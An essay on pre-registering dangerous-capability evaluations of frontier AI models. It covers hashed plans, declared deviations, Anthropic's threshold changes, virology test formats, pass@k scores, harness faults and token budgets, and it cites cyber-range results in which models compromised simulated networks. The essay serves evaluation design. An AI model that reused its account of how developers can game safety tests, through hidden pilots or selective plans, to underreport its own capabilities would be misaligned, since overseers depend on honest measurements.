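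A developer that doesn't want to share the plan yet can publish a cryptographic hash of it. SHA-256, a standard hash function, turns a file of any length into a string of 64 characters. The same file always produces the same string, changing even a comma produces a completely different one, and nobody has published a practical way to build a second file that matches. The developer posts the string somewhere it cannot backdate the entry, such as a regulator's log. After the run, the developer shows the plan to an auditor, who recomputes the string and checks that it matches the one posted.

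An outsider could work out a short, predictable plan from its hash by trying every plausible budget and threshold until the hashes match, so the developer should add a long random passage to the file before hashing it. The developer must also keep the file unchanged. The most serious weakness is that a developer could publish five hashes, one for each of Model M's configurations, and later reveal only the convenient plan. Numbering the hashes and requiring the developer to show the auditor the file behind each one prevents this. The safest course is to publish the hash and also deposit the text with a custodian, who can notice problems that a hash hides, such as a missing stopping rule.

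### One registration for many releases

Writing a full plan for every release would soon delay releases or produce forms that nobody reads. Anthropic had a similar problem with the first version of its policy, which required evaluations every three months. The company found that this schedule led teams to test often instead of improving the tests, and it lengthened the interval in 2024.

A developer can instead register Model M and all its successors for the next twelve months. The initial filing then covers the whole family, and each release needs only the short final filing, with the snapshot, prompts, scaffold and exploratory runs. The plan should specify which models belong to the family. Anthropic already expects to analyse similar models together in its risk reports and to justify the groupings. If it registered a family, it would have to justify the grouping before seeing the scores.

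The developer must also report every snapshot that went through a confirmatory run, including those it never released. Otherwise it could test five nearly identical snapshots and release whichever happened to score 19%. If a twelve-month plan goes out of date early, for instance because customers can now buy budgets far above 10M tokens, the developer should amend it before testing the next release.

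### Declaring a deviation

Like CONSORT, Vaccaro allows departures from a plan if researchers disclose and justify them. A useful disclosure states what changed, when and why, whether anyone had seen scores by then, and the result under the original plan, if there is one.

Suppose Model M's testers find after 60 items that the search tool has been returning empty pages. They repair it and run those items again. The declaration gives the date of the repair and the number of items solved before it (9 of 60) and after it (16), so readers can see why the higher figure is the right one. If the testers had instead cut the budget to 1M tokens halfway through to save money, declaring the cut would be honest, but the run would no longer support the registered conclusion.

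On the public history page for its policy, Anthropic (2026) reports four departures from the policy's rules in the first year. It finished one round of evaluations three days late. It replaced the policy's autonomy tasks with others it thought better. Some tests lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. The tests in one area were not designed to establish the safety margin mentioned in the policy. Anthropic judged that all four posed minimal risk.

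The missing elicitation techniques matter most because omitting them lowers scores. Anthropic had disclosed the omission in an internal report and considered a substantial underestimate unlikely. A registration would have shown the omission beside the scores it affected, so outsiders could have estimated that risk themselves.

### Anthropic's record of changed thresholds

Anthropic published nine versions of the policy between September 2023 and July 2026. It commits to publishing each new version by the day it takes effect and to logging the differences. It also provides a redline, a copy with the changes marked, for five versions, including 3.4, which Anthropic (2026) still listed as current on 2 December. It provides no redline for versions 2.0 and 3.0, which were major overhauls, or for 2.1, which added a threshold.

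Anthropic's August risk report contains two threshold changes. The company made one of them, for novel chemical and biological weapons, in May to better track the threat "of concern". The threshold now depends on whether a model could substitute for the world-leading specialists a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz worries that this leaves out other routes to such a weapon.

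Anthropic has changed its threshold for automated AI research more than once. A company reaches the threshold if its models could replace all its research staff at competitive cost, or if AI could plausibly be the cause of a doubling in the pace of AI progress. In April, Anthropic clarified that the doubling referred to progress, not researchers' productivity. It calls this update minor on the history page, but the policy's changelog mentions "some substantive changes" to the threshold. Readers can use the redline to judge for themselves. On 8 July, Anthropic added that a steady or slowing pace would not count, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. The company wants the threshold to mark the start of runaway improvement, and a steady pace might continue without speeding up.

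The August report covers models as of 15 July, a week after that last change. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from those models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. There is little evidence that Anthropic changed the threshold to keep its models under it. Its reason for the change is coherent, and on 10 November it declared the threshold met under the new wording. But readers can't tell from the published history whether this was a motive, because Anthropic doesn't record there which results its staff had seen when they rewrote the threshold.

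A registry could require that information, and could also require the company to apply the old and new wording to the same models and report both verdicts. An outside body would hold the dated copies, which Anthropic currently hosts itself. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the AI governance research centre GovAI, welcomes the risk reports but notes that they "still largely rely on self-reporting".

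The November declaration also showed why a registered plan should specify in advance whether a threshold refers to a single model or to the company's direction. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic based the declaration on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, the company had published a system card in which it judged, with some uncertainty, that its newest model had not met the threshold. Both statements can be true, since the declaration was about the company's direction and the system card was about a single model.

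Mowshowitz thinks companies should honour a threshold even when they believe crossing it was harmless, because people under pressure to release a model will find reasons to discount the threshold. He accepts that a company must sometimes relax a rule, since otherwise it would never dare to write a strict one, but he wants a much stronger justification when the change responds to a pending event. A registry could limit a relaxed threshold to models that nobody had begun to test.

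Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* comes closer to a registry entry, because it archives old safety goals in their original wording. On 19 February 2026, Anthropic set a goal to find jailbreaks, by January 2027, at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty combined. The archive gives that text, the target date and the outcome (completed on 6 October) together. The test was loose, though, because a report would assess whether the internal findings were "more substantial in aggregate", which leaves a lot to decide later.

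None of these documents is a plan for a particular evaluation. In October 2024, Anthropic stopped tying its thresholds to prespecified tests, arguing that fixed tests can miss new risks or be too strict, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one. This is a good reason to keep test details out of a policy meant to last for years, but it has less force against a plan that a developer files weeks before a run, using the best test it has at the time.

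### The debate over pre-registering AI experiments

Vaccaro's main argument for pre-registration is that researchers can run the same AI experiment in very many defensible ways. The paper tests language models for anchoring, the tendency of people to let a number they have just seen pull their estimates towards it. Combining nine models, three system prompts, three sizes of anchor, three ways of presenting it, five questions and two rules for outliers gave 2,430 versions. On an index where people typically score between 0.3 and 0.6, the results ranged from below zero, meaning that estimates moved away from the anchor, to above 1. A researcher could therefore have reported human-like anchoring or none at all by choosing which versions to include. Vaccaro offers this only as an illustration, and the spread overstates how much is arbitrary, since part of it presumably reflects real differences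 between models and questions.

Critics reply that AI experiments are too cheap for registration to constrain researchers. Vaccaro quotes Horton and colleagues, who write that if a run costs $1 and takes 30 seconds, "it is hard to see what the benefit would be." Vaccaro answers that cheap runs make the temptation worse, and adds that registries are widely endorsed for reviews of published studies, even though researchers can also reanalyse those studies at almost no cost. This is a reason for some restraint in AI research, but it does not show that a filing date provides that restraint.

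Safety tests also differ a lot in how many tokens they use. Model M's 1M-token run uses at most 100 million tokens, while the main configuration could use 5 billion. The weak runs that favour the developer therefore take the fewest tokens to repeat in secret, which is a strong reason to fix the token budget before the model exists.

Secret pilots are a harder problem. Vaccaro's template requires researchers to disclose their pilots, including how many prompts they tried and on which models, and to confirm that data collection hasn't begun. People can lie on the form, as Vaccaro concedes, but a lie leaves a record that others may later show to be false. In a company, an auditor could compare the declared runs with computing records and question staff, though this would miss some hidden runs. Even so, a developer that wanted to hide a bad pilot would have to make a false statement, whereas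 today it can say nothing.

Registration works for estimates as well as hypothesis tests, although some complain that it suits estimates less well. As Vaccaro notes, researchers can register the quantity they want to estimate, the metric and the cut-off without any test of significance. Model M's plan, which contains no hypothesis test, commits the developer to five scores and to what it will do about them.

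Others fear that rigid plans would discourage discovery, since researchers have found some important model behaviours by accident. Vaccaro replies that researchers can still explore and publish what they find, as long as they label it as exploratory. That works for academic papers, but in a safety report the label could become an excuse to play down an alarming result, so it has to be paired with the commitment to report high exploratory scores. Planning also takes time, as Vaccaro admits, and a small team may have to give up some testing to do it.

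In *Does Preregistration Improve the Credibility of Research Findings?* (2020), Rubin argues that readers need good reasons for the method used, access to the data, materials and code, and a demonstration that the conclusion holds under other reasonable choices, but don't need to know what the researchers originally planned. For example, if researchers test whether jelly beans of 20 colours cause acne and report only the green ones, anyone who opens the data will find the other 19.

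For AI, this works when outsiders have access to the model and the test. If a bias evaluation uses public questions and a model that anyone can query, critics can try other prompts and metrics, so registration adds less. Vaccaro objects that publishing the code for a final run doesn't reveal the abandoned runs, and that busy reviewers seldom look for alternatives. In a dangerous-capability evaluation, the developer may also have to withhold the test items, the transcripts and the version of the model without safeguards. As Rubin expects, a sharp reader of Model M's report would ask what happened at 10M tokens, but they would have no way to find out. Registration is most useful for evaluations like this, provided someone independent can see the plan.

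Rubin also observes that a strong justification in an unregistered study is more convincing than a weak one in a registered study. So the developer must justify Model M's token budget whether or not it registers the plan.

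## Fixing the test version, the summary score and the threshold

Model M's registration specifies a test set, a metric and a 20% threshold without justifying them. A different choice of any one can turn a pass into a fail for the same model.

### One virology test, several versions

Many developers use the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which measures how well a model troubleshoots laboratory work on viruses. According to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, 68 virologists contributed more than 500 questions from their laboratory experience. Other experts reviewed the questions blind, and SecureBio dropped those that non-experts could answer by searching the web. That left 322 questions, 221 of them with an image.

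Testers can ask these questions in a single-answer format, where the model picks the one correct option, or in a multiple-response format, which SecureBio recommends. In the multiple-response format, the model gets credit only if it selects every correct statement and no incorrect ones.

Question format made a large difference in a 2025 comparison of OpenAI's o3 and the earlier o1, both long since replaced by newer models. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, write that OpenAI used single-answer questions in its report on o3, and that SecureBio later tested both models with multiple-response questions.

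| Format | o1 | o3 | Apparent result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single answer | 59% | 59% | No improvement |
| Multiple response | 35% | 44% | Improvement of 9 points |

If OpenAI had set a threshold of 50%, both models would have exceeded it in the first format and neither in the second.

Reed and colleagues suggest that the single-answer version may have been saturated, meaning better models no longer score higher on it. Scores can level off well below 100% if some questions are ambiguous or the answer key contains mistakes. SecureBio noticed a few VCT questions on which models consistently disagreed with the experts' answers. When a test is saturated, equal scores are not evidence that a new model is as weak as an old one.

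The multiple-response format separates models better because a model must judge every statement correctly to get the question right. If a question has six statements and the model's errors are independent, a model that judges each statement correctly 85% of the time gets the whole question right 0.85^6 ≈ 38% of the time. A model that is right about 88% of statements gets 0.88^6 ≈ 46%, so a gap of three points grows to more than eight. Guessing also helps less, because a random guess succeeds one time in 64 on six true-or-false statements, compared with one time in five on a single-answer question with five options.

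Saturation may not fully explain the tie. With about 300 questions, a score has a standard error of nearly three points, so chance could have hidden a modest improvement. OpenAI also used an early version of the test with slightly different questions. SecureBio's advice came out after the o3 report, so OpenAI did not ignore it. In the same report, OpenAI clearly explained its change of format for another test, ProtocolQA.

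### Matching the human baseline to the format

A human baseline is the score people get on the same test. SecureBio's virologists averaged 22.1% in the multiple-response format, on questions chosen to match their expertise. In that format, o3 scored 44%, about twice the experts' average. Comparing the experts' average with o3's single-answer score of 59% makes the model look almost three times as good as an expert.

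A single-answer baseline can't be calculated from the virologists' 22.1%. They would presumably have done much better with only one option to find, and if they had scored 65%, o3's 59% would have been below expert level. In this case the matched comparison confirms that o3 was ahead, since it beat 94% of the virologists on their own questions. But a weak model that scored 30% on single-answer questions, little better than guessing, would also appear to beat the experts.

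Even careful readers can end up comparing scores from different versions of a test. Google DeepMind tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on single-answer VCT questions and published no human baseline. When Reed and colleagues added a human baseline to Google's chart, they only had a figure for the multiple-response format, and they note the mismatch in the caption.

More versions of the test have since appeared. In its 2025 comparison of developers, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, listed a version with images at Anthropic, a single-choice version at Google DeepMind and a text-only version at xAI. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) documents its choice of version well. It specifies the multiple-response format and the 107 text-only questions out of 279, gives the experts' score on that subset (21.1%), and warns readers not to apply the results to the full test.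 Its total of 279 questions also differs from SecureBio's original 322, so a test's name is not enough to identify the version used.

Updating a test's software can change how models rank. When Anthropic updated its VCT set-up for its September 2026 system card on Claude Mythos 5.1, Claude Opus 5 fell from 0.59 to 0.55 and Claude Mythos 5 rose from 0.56 to 0.59. Anthropic does not consider the differences meaningful, and both models are far above its threshold of 0.221, the experts' average. A rule that compared each model with its predecessor would have been more sensitive to the update. Anthropic was right to publish the old and new scores together, because this lets readers separate a change in the test from a change in the model.

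Comparisons across years need the same care. In April 2026, SecureBio measured 52.0% for a pre-release version of GPT-5.5, higher than the score of any human expert who had taken the test. A reader who compared this with only the 59% in OpenAI's o3 report would think the company's models had got worse.

### Choosing the summary score

Testers usually run a test several times and then reduce the results to one number. The mean is the average score across runs, and the maximum is the score of the best run. Pass@1 is the chance that the model solves an item on its first attempt, and pass@k is the chance that it solves the item in at least one of k attempts.

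Suppose an invented Model N takes a 100-item test five times. It solves 12 items in all five runs, 5 in only two runs, 20 in only one run and 63 in none. That makes 90 successes in 500 attempts. It scores 15%, 16%, 18%, 19% and 22% on the five runs, and the threshold is again 20%.

| Summary score | Result | Question it answers | Against 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 18% | How well does the model do in a typical run? | Below |
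| Maximum | 22% | What was the best run anyone saw? | Above |
| pass@1 | 18% | How often does someone who tries once succeed? | Below |
| pass@2 | 23.5% | How many items does the model solve within two attempts? | Above |
| pass@5 | 37% | How many items does it solve within five attempts? | Above |

The mean and pass@1 are the same here because every item is scored as either right or wrong. With partial credit they can differ a lot. For example, a model might average 60% of the marks for a laboratory protocol without ever writing one that works.

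To work out pass@k from n attempts at an item, of which c succeeded, the tester calculates the chance that k attempts picked at random from the n include a success:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. For an item that Model N solved once in five attempts, pass@2 is 1 − 6/10 = 40%. For an item it solved twice, pass@2 is 70%. Across the test, the expected number of items solved within two attempts is 12 + (20 × 0.4) + (5 × 0.7) = 23.5.

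Testers should not calculate pass@5 from the average success rate. If every item had the same 18% chance of success, five attempts would solve 1 − 0.82^5 ≈ 63% of them. Model N solves only 37%, because it cannot solve most of the items, however many attempts it gets.

The right summary score depends on how easily the attacker can detect a wrong answer and try again. Someone attacking a computer system can try an exploit, see that it failed and ask again, so pass@k with a large k is appropriate. A novice following a protocol for growing a virus may not discover a mistake for weeks and may never learn which step was wrong, so pass@1 is closer to the real risk. The developer should justify its choice of k by how many answers an attacker could realistically check.

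McCaslin and colleagues expect the mean and the maximum to be the most informative scores in most cases. For dangerous capabilities, they give the maximum extra weight because a single answer may be enough to cause harm, and because the best run may indicate what the model could do with a better scaffold. The maximum is most useful for open-ended tasks. On a long list of short questions, the best score is partly luck and tends to rise with the number of runs. A maximum therefore means little unless the report gives that number.

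In one of Anthropic's tests of Mythos 5.1, the model studies measurements of some RNA sequences, predicts the scores of others and designs new ones. Anthropic gave the model eight attempts and compared its mean score with the scores of 57 skilled people, using two thresholds, the 75th percentile of those people and the best of them. On prediction, the model's mean passed the first threshold and also the 90th percentile, but Anthropic does not report that it passed the second. One of the eight attempts beat the best human, so a rule based on the maximum would have put the model over both thresholds.

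Comparing the model's best of eight attempts with people who tried once favors the model, which is a reason to use its average. But the best score among 57 people is also a maximum, so requiring the model's average to beat it makes the capability easy to rule out. Anthropic disclosed the winning attempt and plotted the individual runs, so readers can apply either rule.

### Rule-in and rule-out thresholds

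A rule-out threshold is a score below which the tester can be confident that a model lacks a capability of concern, and a rule-in threshold is a score above which the tester can be confident that the model has it. The two scores often differ. In an invented example from McCaslin and colleagues, science undergraduates score 60% on a multiple-choice test of laboratory troubleshooting. A model that scores below 60% almost certainly lacks expert skill, because the test is much easier than real laboratory work. A score above 60% is only weak evidence of that skill, so the developer has to test further.

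Easy tests are therefore good for ruling a capability out, and hard, realistic ones for ruling it in. But current models pass most of the easy tests. The research organisation Epoch AI found that most public multiple-choice tests of biological risk had saturated quickly, though the VCT was an exception at the time. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that many tasks no longer provide information, although a set of hard ones still separates models. If a model passes every easy test, that doesn't show the model is dangerous, but the developer has lost the easiest way to show that it isn't.

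Many thresholds use human experts as the reference point. The report has to say who the experts were, how much time they had and what incentive they had to try hard. McCaslin and colleagues warn that a poorly motivated group will produce a low baseline and make models look more dangerous than they are. The choice between an average expert and the best one matters just as much, as the RNA task shows.

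The threshold also needs a safety margin, since users may find better ways to use a model after its release. Suppose a score of 26% would worry Model M's developer, and the developer expects users to get scores 1.3 times as high as its own within a few months. It should then set the threshold at 26 / 1.3 = 20%.

Measurement error is another reason for caution. When Model M solves 19 of 100 items, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 12.5% to 28%, assuming the items are a random sample of the tasks that matter. The interval includes the 20% threshold, so the developer can't use this score to rule out the capability. The whole interval would be below 20% only if Model M solved 12 items or fewer. With 400 items, a score of 16% would be low enough. When the interval includes the threshold, the developer can test more items or treat the capability as present.

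Repeating the same questions doesn't show how much a score depends on which questions were chosen. SecureBio gives GPT-5.5's VCT score as 52.0% ± 0.3%, from at least ten runs. A margin that narrow can only reflect variation between runs. If the score on these 322 questions is used to estimate performance on virology troubleshooting in general, the uncertainty could be as much as five percentage points either way.

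An estimate's range can also extend to both sides of a threshold, such as the doubling in the pace of progress that Anthropic uses in its threshold for automated AI research. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) cites a METR estimate that AI was speeding up research and development inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly up to 3. If METR and Anthropic are measuring the same thing, which is not certain, the central figure is just below a doubling, but the range does not rule one out.

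### When tests disagree

Developers rarely rely on one test, so they need a rule for combining several. Suppose each of three independent tests flags a dangerous model 80% of the time and an acceptable model 10% of the time.

| The developer treats the capability as present if | Dangerous models caught | Acceptable models flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Any test flags it | 99% | 27% |
| At least two tests flag it | 90% | 3% |
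| All three tests flag it | 51% | 0.1% |

Because each of these rules is defensible in some setting, the developer has to choose one before seeing the results. Real tests also tend to share weaknesses, so a second clean result usually adds less evidence than the table implies.

Counting tests makes sense only if they deserve similar weight. Anthropic ran three kinds of automated test on Mythos 5.1 for help with known biological weapons. The model scored 0.81 and 0.87 on the two long virology tasks, above the 0.80 threshold, and its VCT score of 0.58 was far above the experts' average. On the third test, designing DNA fragments that evade the screening of orders, it met all five criteria for only one of ten pathogens, when even Anthropic's "low concern" level required all ten.

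Anthropic concluded that the model "may cross" its threshold and kept the corresponding safeguards, which seems right. The company doubts the third test, whose automatic grader can reject workable designs and accept useless ones, and plans to retire it. A low score could outweigh two high ones if it came from a valid test of a step that no attacker could avoid, but this test doesn't meet that standard.

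### Rule-out claims in 2026

A model reaches OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. Early test results for its forthcoming model Astra were strong enough that OpenAI wrote in August 2026, "we cannot rule out Critical capability level at this time." It slowed the release as a result, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). On 3 September, OpenAI announced in its *Safety overview* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra did meet the threshold. Treating the unfinished evidence as clearance in August would have been wrong.

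Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 did not cross the CB-2 threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons because the model could not replace the rare experts needed to develop them. The system card's summary says the company holds this judgement "with some uncertainty", a qualification that summaries usually omit. The detailed chapter states the conclusion more firmly, saying that the model "does not cross" the threshold.

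In a harder case from the same document, a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards ran simulated influence campaigns and scored in the range that Anthropic associates with its threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result "inconclusive" because the test appeared saturated and the targets were simulated people. Both are good reasons to doubt the test. But the targets would also have been simulated if the model had scored low, and readers can't know whether Anthropic would then have called the result inconclusive too. They could know this if Anthropic had written down beforehand what a high score would mean.

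### Should experts decide instead?

Some people object that any fixed number is arbitrary. Nothing changes in the world when a model's score on a virology task goes from 0.79 to 0.81, and the experts' average of 22.1% depends on which virologists SecureBio happened to recruit. Tests also become outdated quickly, and experts can notice things that no score captures. Anthropic considers its automated tests necessary but not sufficient for judging models as strong as Mythos 5.1. *Section 2*, an online summary of part of the Claude Mythos Preview system card, notes that the version of Anthropic's policy adopted in February 2026 puts less emphasis on rule-in and rule-out thresholds and more on the overall risk.

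Experts' ratings need a decision rule too, though the objection is right that a score alone shouldn't settle a decision like CB-2. In the tests of Mythos 5.1, experts rated the model's help from 0, for nothing beyond a textbook or a simple web search, to 4, for the insight of a world-leading specialist. Two chemistry experts gave it a 3, comparable to a knowledgeable expert, and a third gave it a 0. The median of those ratings is 3, the mean is 2, and nobody gave a 4. Whether the chemists found a worrying capability depends on which of these results the rule uses, just as it did for Model N.

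Outsiders also find it hard to check a judgement that has no stated conditions. Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic's decision that the later Mythos 5.2 did not reach CB-2, and thinks such decisions are usually good. Still, he describes the process as gathering data and then going by "vibes", and asks what higher number would have changed the answer. Reed and colleagues examined three of the most detailed model reports from spring 2025 and found that none specified what evidence would have overturned its conclusions.

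A developer can set a threshold based on expert judgement in advance as easily as a numerical one. It can name the reviewers, give them a rating scale and commit to treating the capability as present if, say, two of them give a 4. McCaslin and colleagues describe another method, in which a panel of biosecurity experts meets over several rounds before the test is run to agree on which scores would be worrying. They also give an example of a mixed rule, under which a model moves to a higher risk level if it meets three of five conditions, including ones based on test scores, the success rate of attacks on the safeguards and a majority vote of experts.

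Anthropic has already done some of this, perhaps without intending to. It based its CB-2 decision on four weaknesses in Mythos 5.1. It had already treated two of them, a lack of original ideas and poor strategic judgement, as disqualifying for Mythos 5, so an outsider could check whether the new model still had them. The other two, misreporting what published studies found and poor technical calibration, came from the new round of expert testing. They may be just as real, but a critic can reasonably ask whether the list will grow each time a model overcomes a weakness on it.

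Recorded criteria will sometimes be wrong, and experts need to be able to overrule them. Wrongly clearing a model is more harmful than wrongly flagging one. If reviewers see something alarming in a model that scored below every threshold, the developer should be free to treat the capability as present immediately. If reviewers want to clear a model that crossed a threshold, the developer should declare a deviation, as with any other change to the plan.

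## Choosing how hard to elicit and how much compute to allow

Once a developer has chosen the test, the summary score and the threshold, it has to decide how hard its testers will work to get a high score. A model may fail an item because it lacks the capability, because it ran out of tokens, or because the test software was broken, and the score is the same in each case. Broken software is the easiest explanation to rule out, so testers should check for it first.

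### Set-up faults that look like incapacity

*Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, a September 2026 audit of cybersecurity tests, ran ten models through eight benchmarks with 48,662 questions in all. One benchmark, SecEval, limits each answer to five tokens, which is enough for a few letters on a multiple-choice test. But the service used to access OpenAI's GPT-5.4 rejected any limit below 16, so all 2,189 questions returned error messages. The scoring software searched these messages for the letters A to D, found some by accident, and gave GPT-5.4 a score of 0.3%. With the limit raised to 16 tokens, the model scored 81.4%.

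Another fault involved a stop sequence, a string of characters that ends a model's reply as soon as it appears. RedSage-Bench uses a line break. Qwen3.6 writes out its reasoning before it answers, and a line break in the reasoning cut off every reply before the answer, so the model scored 0.0%. It scored 85.9% when the researchers removed the stop sequence, allowed enough tokens for the reasoning to finish and stripped the reasoning out before grading.

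Decoding settings, which control how randomly a model chooses each token, caused a third large error. The paper that introduced the CyberMetric benchmark specifies random sampling, but its released code in effect always takes the most likely token. Primus-Merged, a small model specialised in cybersecurity, scored 17.2% with the code's settings and 57.2% with the paper's. The model's knowledge was the same in both cases, and most of the gain came from the grader being able to read more of its replies.

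These are extreme cases, each from a single model. The decoding change moved the scores of eight of the ten models by three points or less. The benchmarks also test knowledge and analysis, not the ability to carry out an attack. So a typical safety score is probably not wrong by 80 points, but a score near zero could easily mean that the test never ran properly.

Testers can find most such faults by counting the replies that are empty, cut off or unreadable, and by reading a sample of the failures. On CyberMetric, for example, one model returned nothing for 490 of 500 questions because of a placeholder in the prompt. Testers can also include a few items so easy that any working set-up would solve them. Counting unusable replies also helps catch inflated scores. On one task, the scoring software left unreadable answers out of the total, so Google's Gemma-4 scored 100% after answering only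 two of 1,000 questions correctly.

### How much difference the token budget makes

Even an evaluation with a sound set-up can stop a capable model before it finishes a task. The most careful measurements of this come from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., June 2026) covers 12 OpenAI and Anthropic models and seven benchmarks. On most of the benchmarks, the models had compute budgets far above the usual ones. The study ran six of the models on the five benchmarks outside cybersecurity and took its cybersecurity results from earlier AISI runs on an overlapping set of models.

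Each model made five attempts at each task under each of two feedback conditions. The software reported whether an answer was correct in the first condition, and only that it had saved the answer in the second. The cyber tests used only the first condition. In the other tests, a model could submit up to 999 answers per attempt. When the record of an attempt grew too long for the model to process at once, the model summarized the earlier part and continued. An attempt ended when the model received confirmation that it had succeeded, when it ran out of tokens, or when a second model judged that it had given essentially the same answer three times in a row.

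| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Budget in the study | Average gain (points) | Where the curves flatten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | Up to 7.3M | 10M | 1.3 | All six models still rising at the cap |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | Up to 16M | 30M | 0.3 | Mixed |
| FrontierMath (expert mathematics) | 1M | 10M | 11.7 | Early for the two oldest models; later ones mostly still rising |
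| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5M | 11.9 | Beyond the usual budget, for most models |
| HealthBench (clinical questions) | 16,000 | 10M | 0.3 | Within the usual budget for all six |
| Capture-the-flag (71 short hacking tasks) | – | 50M | – | All ten models still rising |
| The Last Ones (attack on a simulated company network) | – | 100M | – | Three of five models still rising |

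The gain depends on where the comparison starts. The TerminalBench score rose by only 1.3 points, but 10M tokens is just 1.4 times the usual maximum of 7.3M. At that rate, a tenfold increase would add about nine points. AISI's later post on the same work, *More compute, more capability*, reports that going from 1M to 10M tokens raised performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25%. Someone could therefore argue that compute matters a lot for software tasks, or hardly at all, depending on which figure they quoted. The FrontierMath figure is also uncertain, since it varied widely between models and is based on 12 problems.

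On HealthBench's medical questions, scores stopped rising at a small token budget. This doesn't establish that a small budget is enough, because nearly all the attempts ended when the model began repeating itself, leaving most of the 10M tokens unused. Letting models submit more than one answer raised the share of attempts above a set threshold by about 14 points. McFadyen and colleagues can't tell whether the curve is flat because the models lack the knowledge, the automatic grader has reached its limit, or the scaffold doesn't suit the task. A flat curve is therefore evidence about a model in one set-up, and scores might rise again with a different scaffold.

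Extra compute probably helps most when a model can check its own work, for instance by running code or trying an exploit. Outside feedback can help in the same way. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 25 points when the software reported whether the model's answer was right, and nine when it didn't. A tester should provide such feedback if the attacker would get it too. Attackers do get it in network attacks, but mostly not in laboratory work.

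Testers also have to decide whether to spend the budget on one long attempt or several short ones. On Humanity's Last Exam, ten short attempts solved 61% of the questions between them, compared with 42% for one attempt with the same total budget. On TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro, splitting the budget helped only when the total was near the cap, because with less, each short attempt ran out of tokens before making much progress. The newest models gained least from splitting. A report that gives a budget of "10M tokens" is therefore incomplete unless it also gives the number of attempts that shared it.

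### Cyber tests with larger budgets

AISI often summarises its cyber results as a time horizon, which is how long a human expert would need for tasks at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. AISI estimates that for the best models of mid-2026, raising the budget from 2.5M to 50M tokens lengthened the horizon on short hacking tasks from about 2 hours to about 14.

This is probably because longer tasks need more tokens. AISI found that the number of tokens needed grows roughly in proportion to how long the task takes a human, from thousands for a one-minute task to millions for an hour's work and billions for a week's. A fixed budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and these are often the ones that matter most for safety. The budget also affects how fast AI seems to be improving. Over the past year of releases, the trend in time horizons was about 60% steeper at 50M tokens than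 at 2.5M.

The 14-hour figure is less certain than the direction of the change. AISI's earlier post on the same set of tasks, *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, reports that the longest task takes 12 hours and only six take eight hours or more. Unless AISI has since added longer tasks, the estimate comes from extending a fitted curve beyond the longest one.

The earlier post also gives good reasons for a low cap. AISI keeps its 2.5M limit so that it can compare models over several years, and because the newest models would otherwise succeed too often for anyone to calculate a horizon. AISI acknowledges that the limit understates what models can do. A low cap is fine for tracking a trend, as long as nobody uses the result to argue that a model lacks a capability.

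AISI had already seen the effect in work with Irregular, a company that tests AI for cybersecurity risks. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, recent models benefited from budgets 10 to 50 times the usual size, and they solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10M to 50M tokens. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of points. AISI gives the example of a model that scores 5% at 2M tokens and might score 30% at 50M. That is about 5.4 points per doubling, so the model would pass a 20% threshold at around 14M tokens. A developer that stopped at 10M would get about 17.5% and report a score below the threshold.

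Cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model must attack in many linked steps, gave similar results. In *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, raising the budget from 10M to 100M tokens brought gains of up to 59%, with no sign of a plateau. The operator needed no special skill to get this improvement. With models released up to February 2026, the best run completed 22 of the 32 steps in a range called The Last Ones.

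By April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had completed all 32 steps of The Last Ones, and a later snapshot of the same model did so in six of ten attempts. According to AISI, no model finished with a budget under 30M tokens. If testers had capped the budget at 10M, they would have recorded a failure for every model, including those that could finish with more tokens.

The newest result is from 1 December 2026. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models broke into Zero Energy, the institute's hardest range, in every completed run. Zero Energy has stronger defences than The Last Ones, and its designers planted no way in. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 out of 12 runs, the fastest of which took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50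 of compute. Readers need to know the conditions behind a success too. In this case, a set-up error gave the models a head start and no security team was defending the network.

### Starting from the attacker

To choose a sensible budget, a developer first has to decide whose abilities the test should represent. McFadyen and colleagues point out that both ends of the curve are useful, since high budgets show what a well-funded group could do and low budgets show what almost anyone could. The three users below are invented, but a developer could write a similar table for each of its dangerous-capability evaluations.

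| User | Resources | Matching test |
|---|---|---|
| Curious novice | A subscription and a few evenings | Public version with safeguards on; ordinary tools; small budgets |
| Small criminal group | $10,000, three months, some programming skill | Serious attempts at jailbreaks; the best public scaffolds; budgets up to what $10,000 buys |
| State agency with stolen model weights | Expert engineers and no practical spending limit | Safeguards removed; fine-tuning; custom scaffold; the largest budget the developer can afford |

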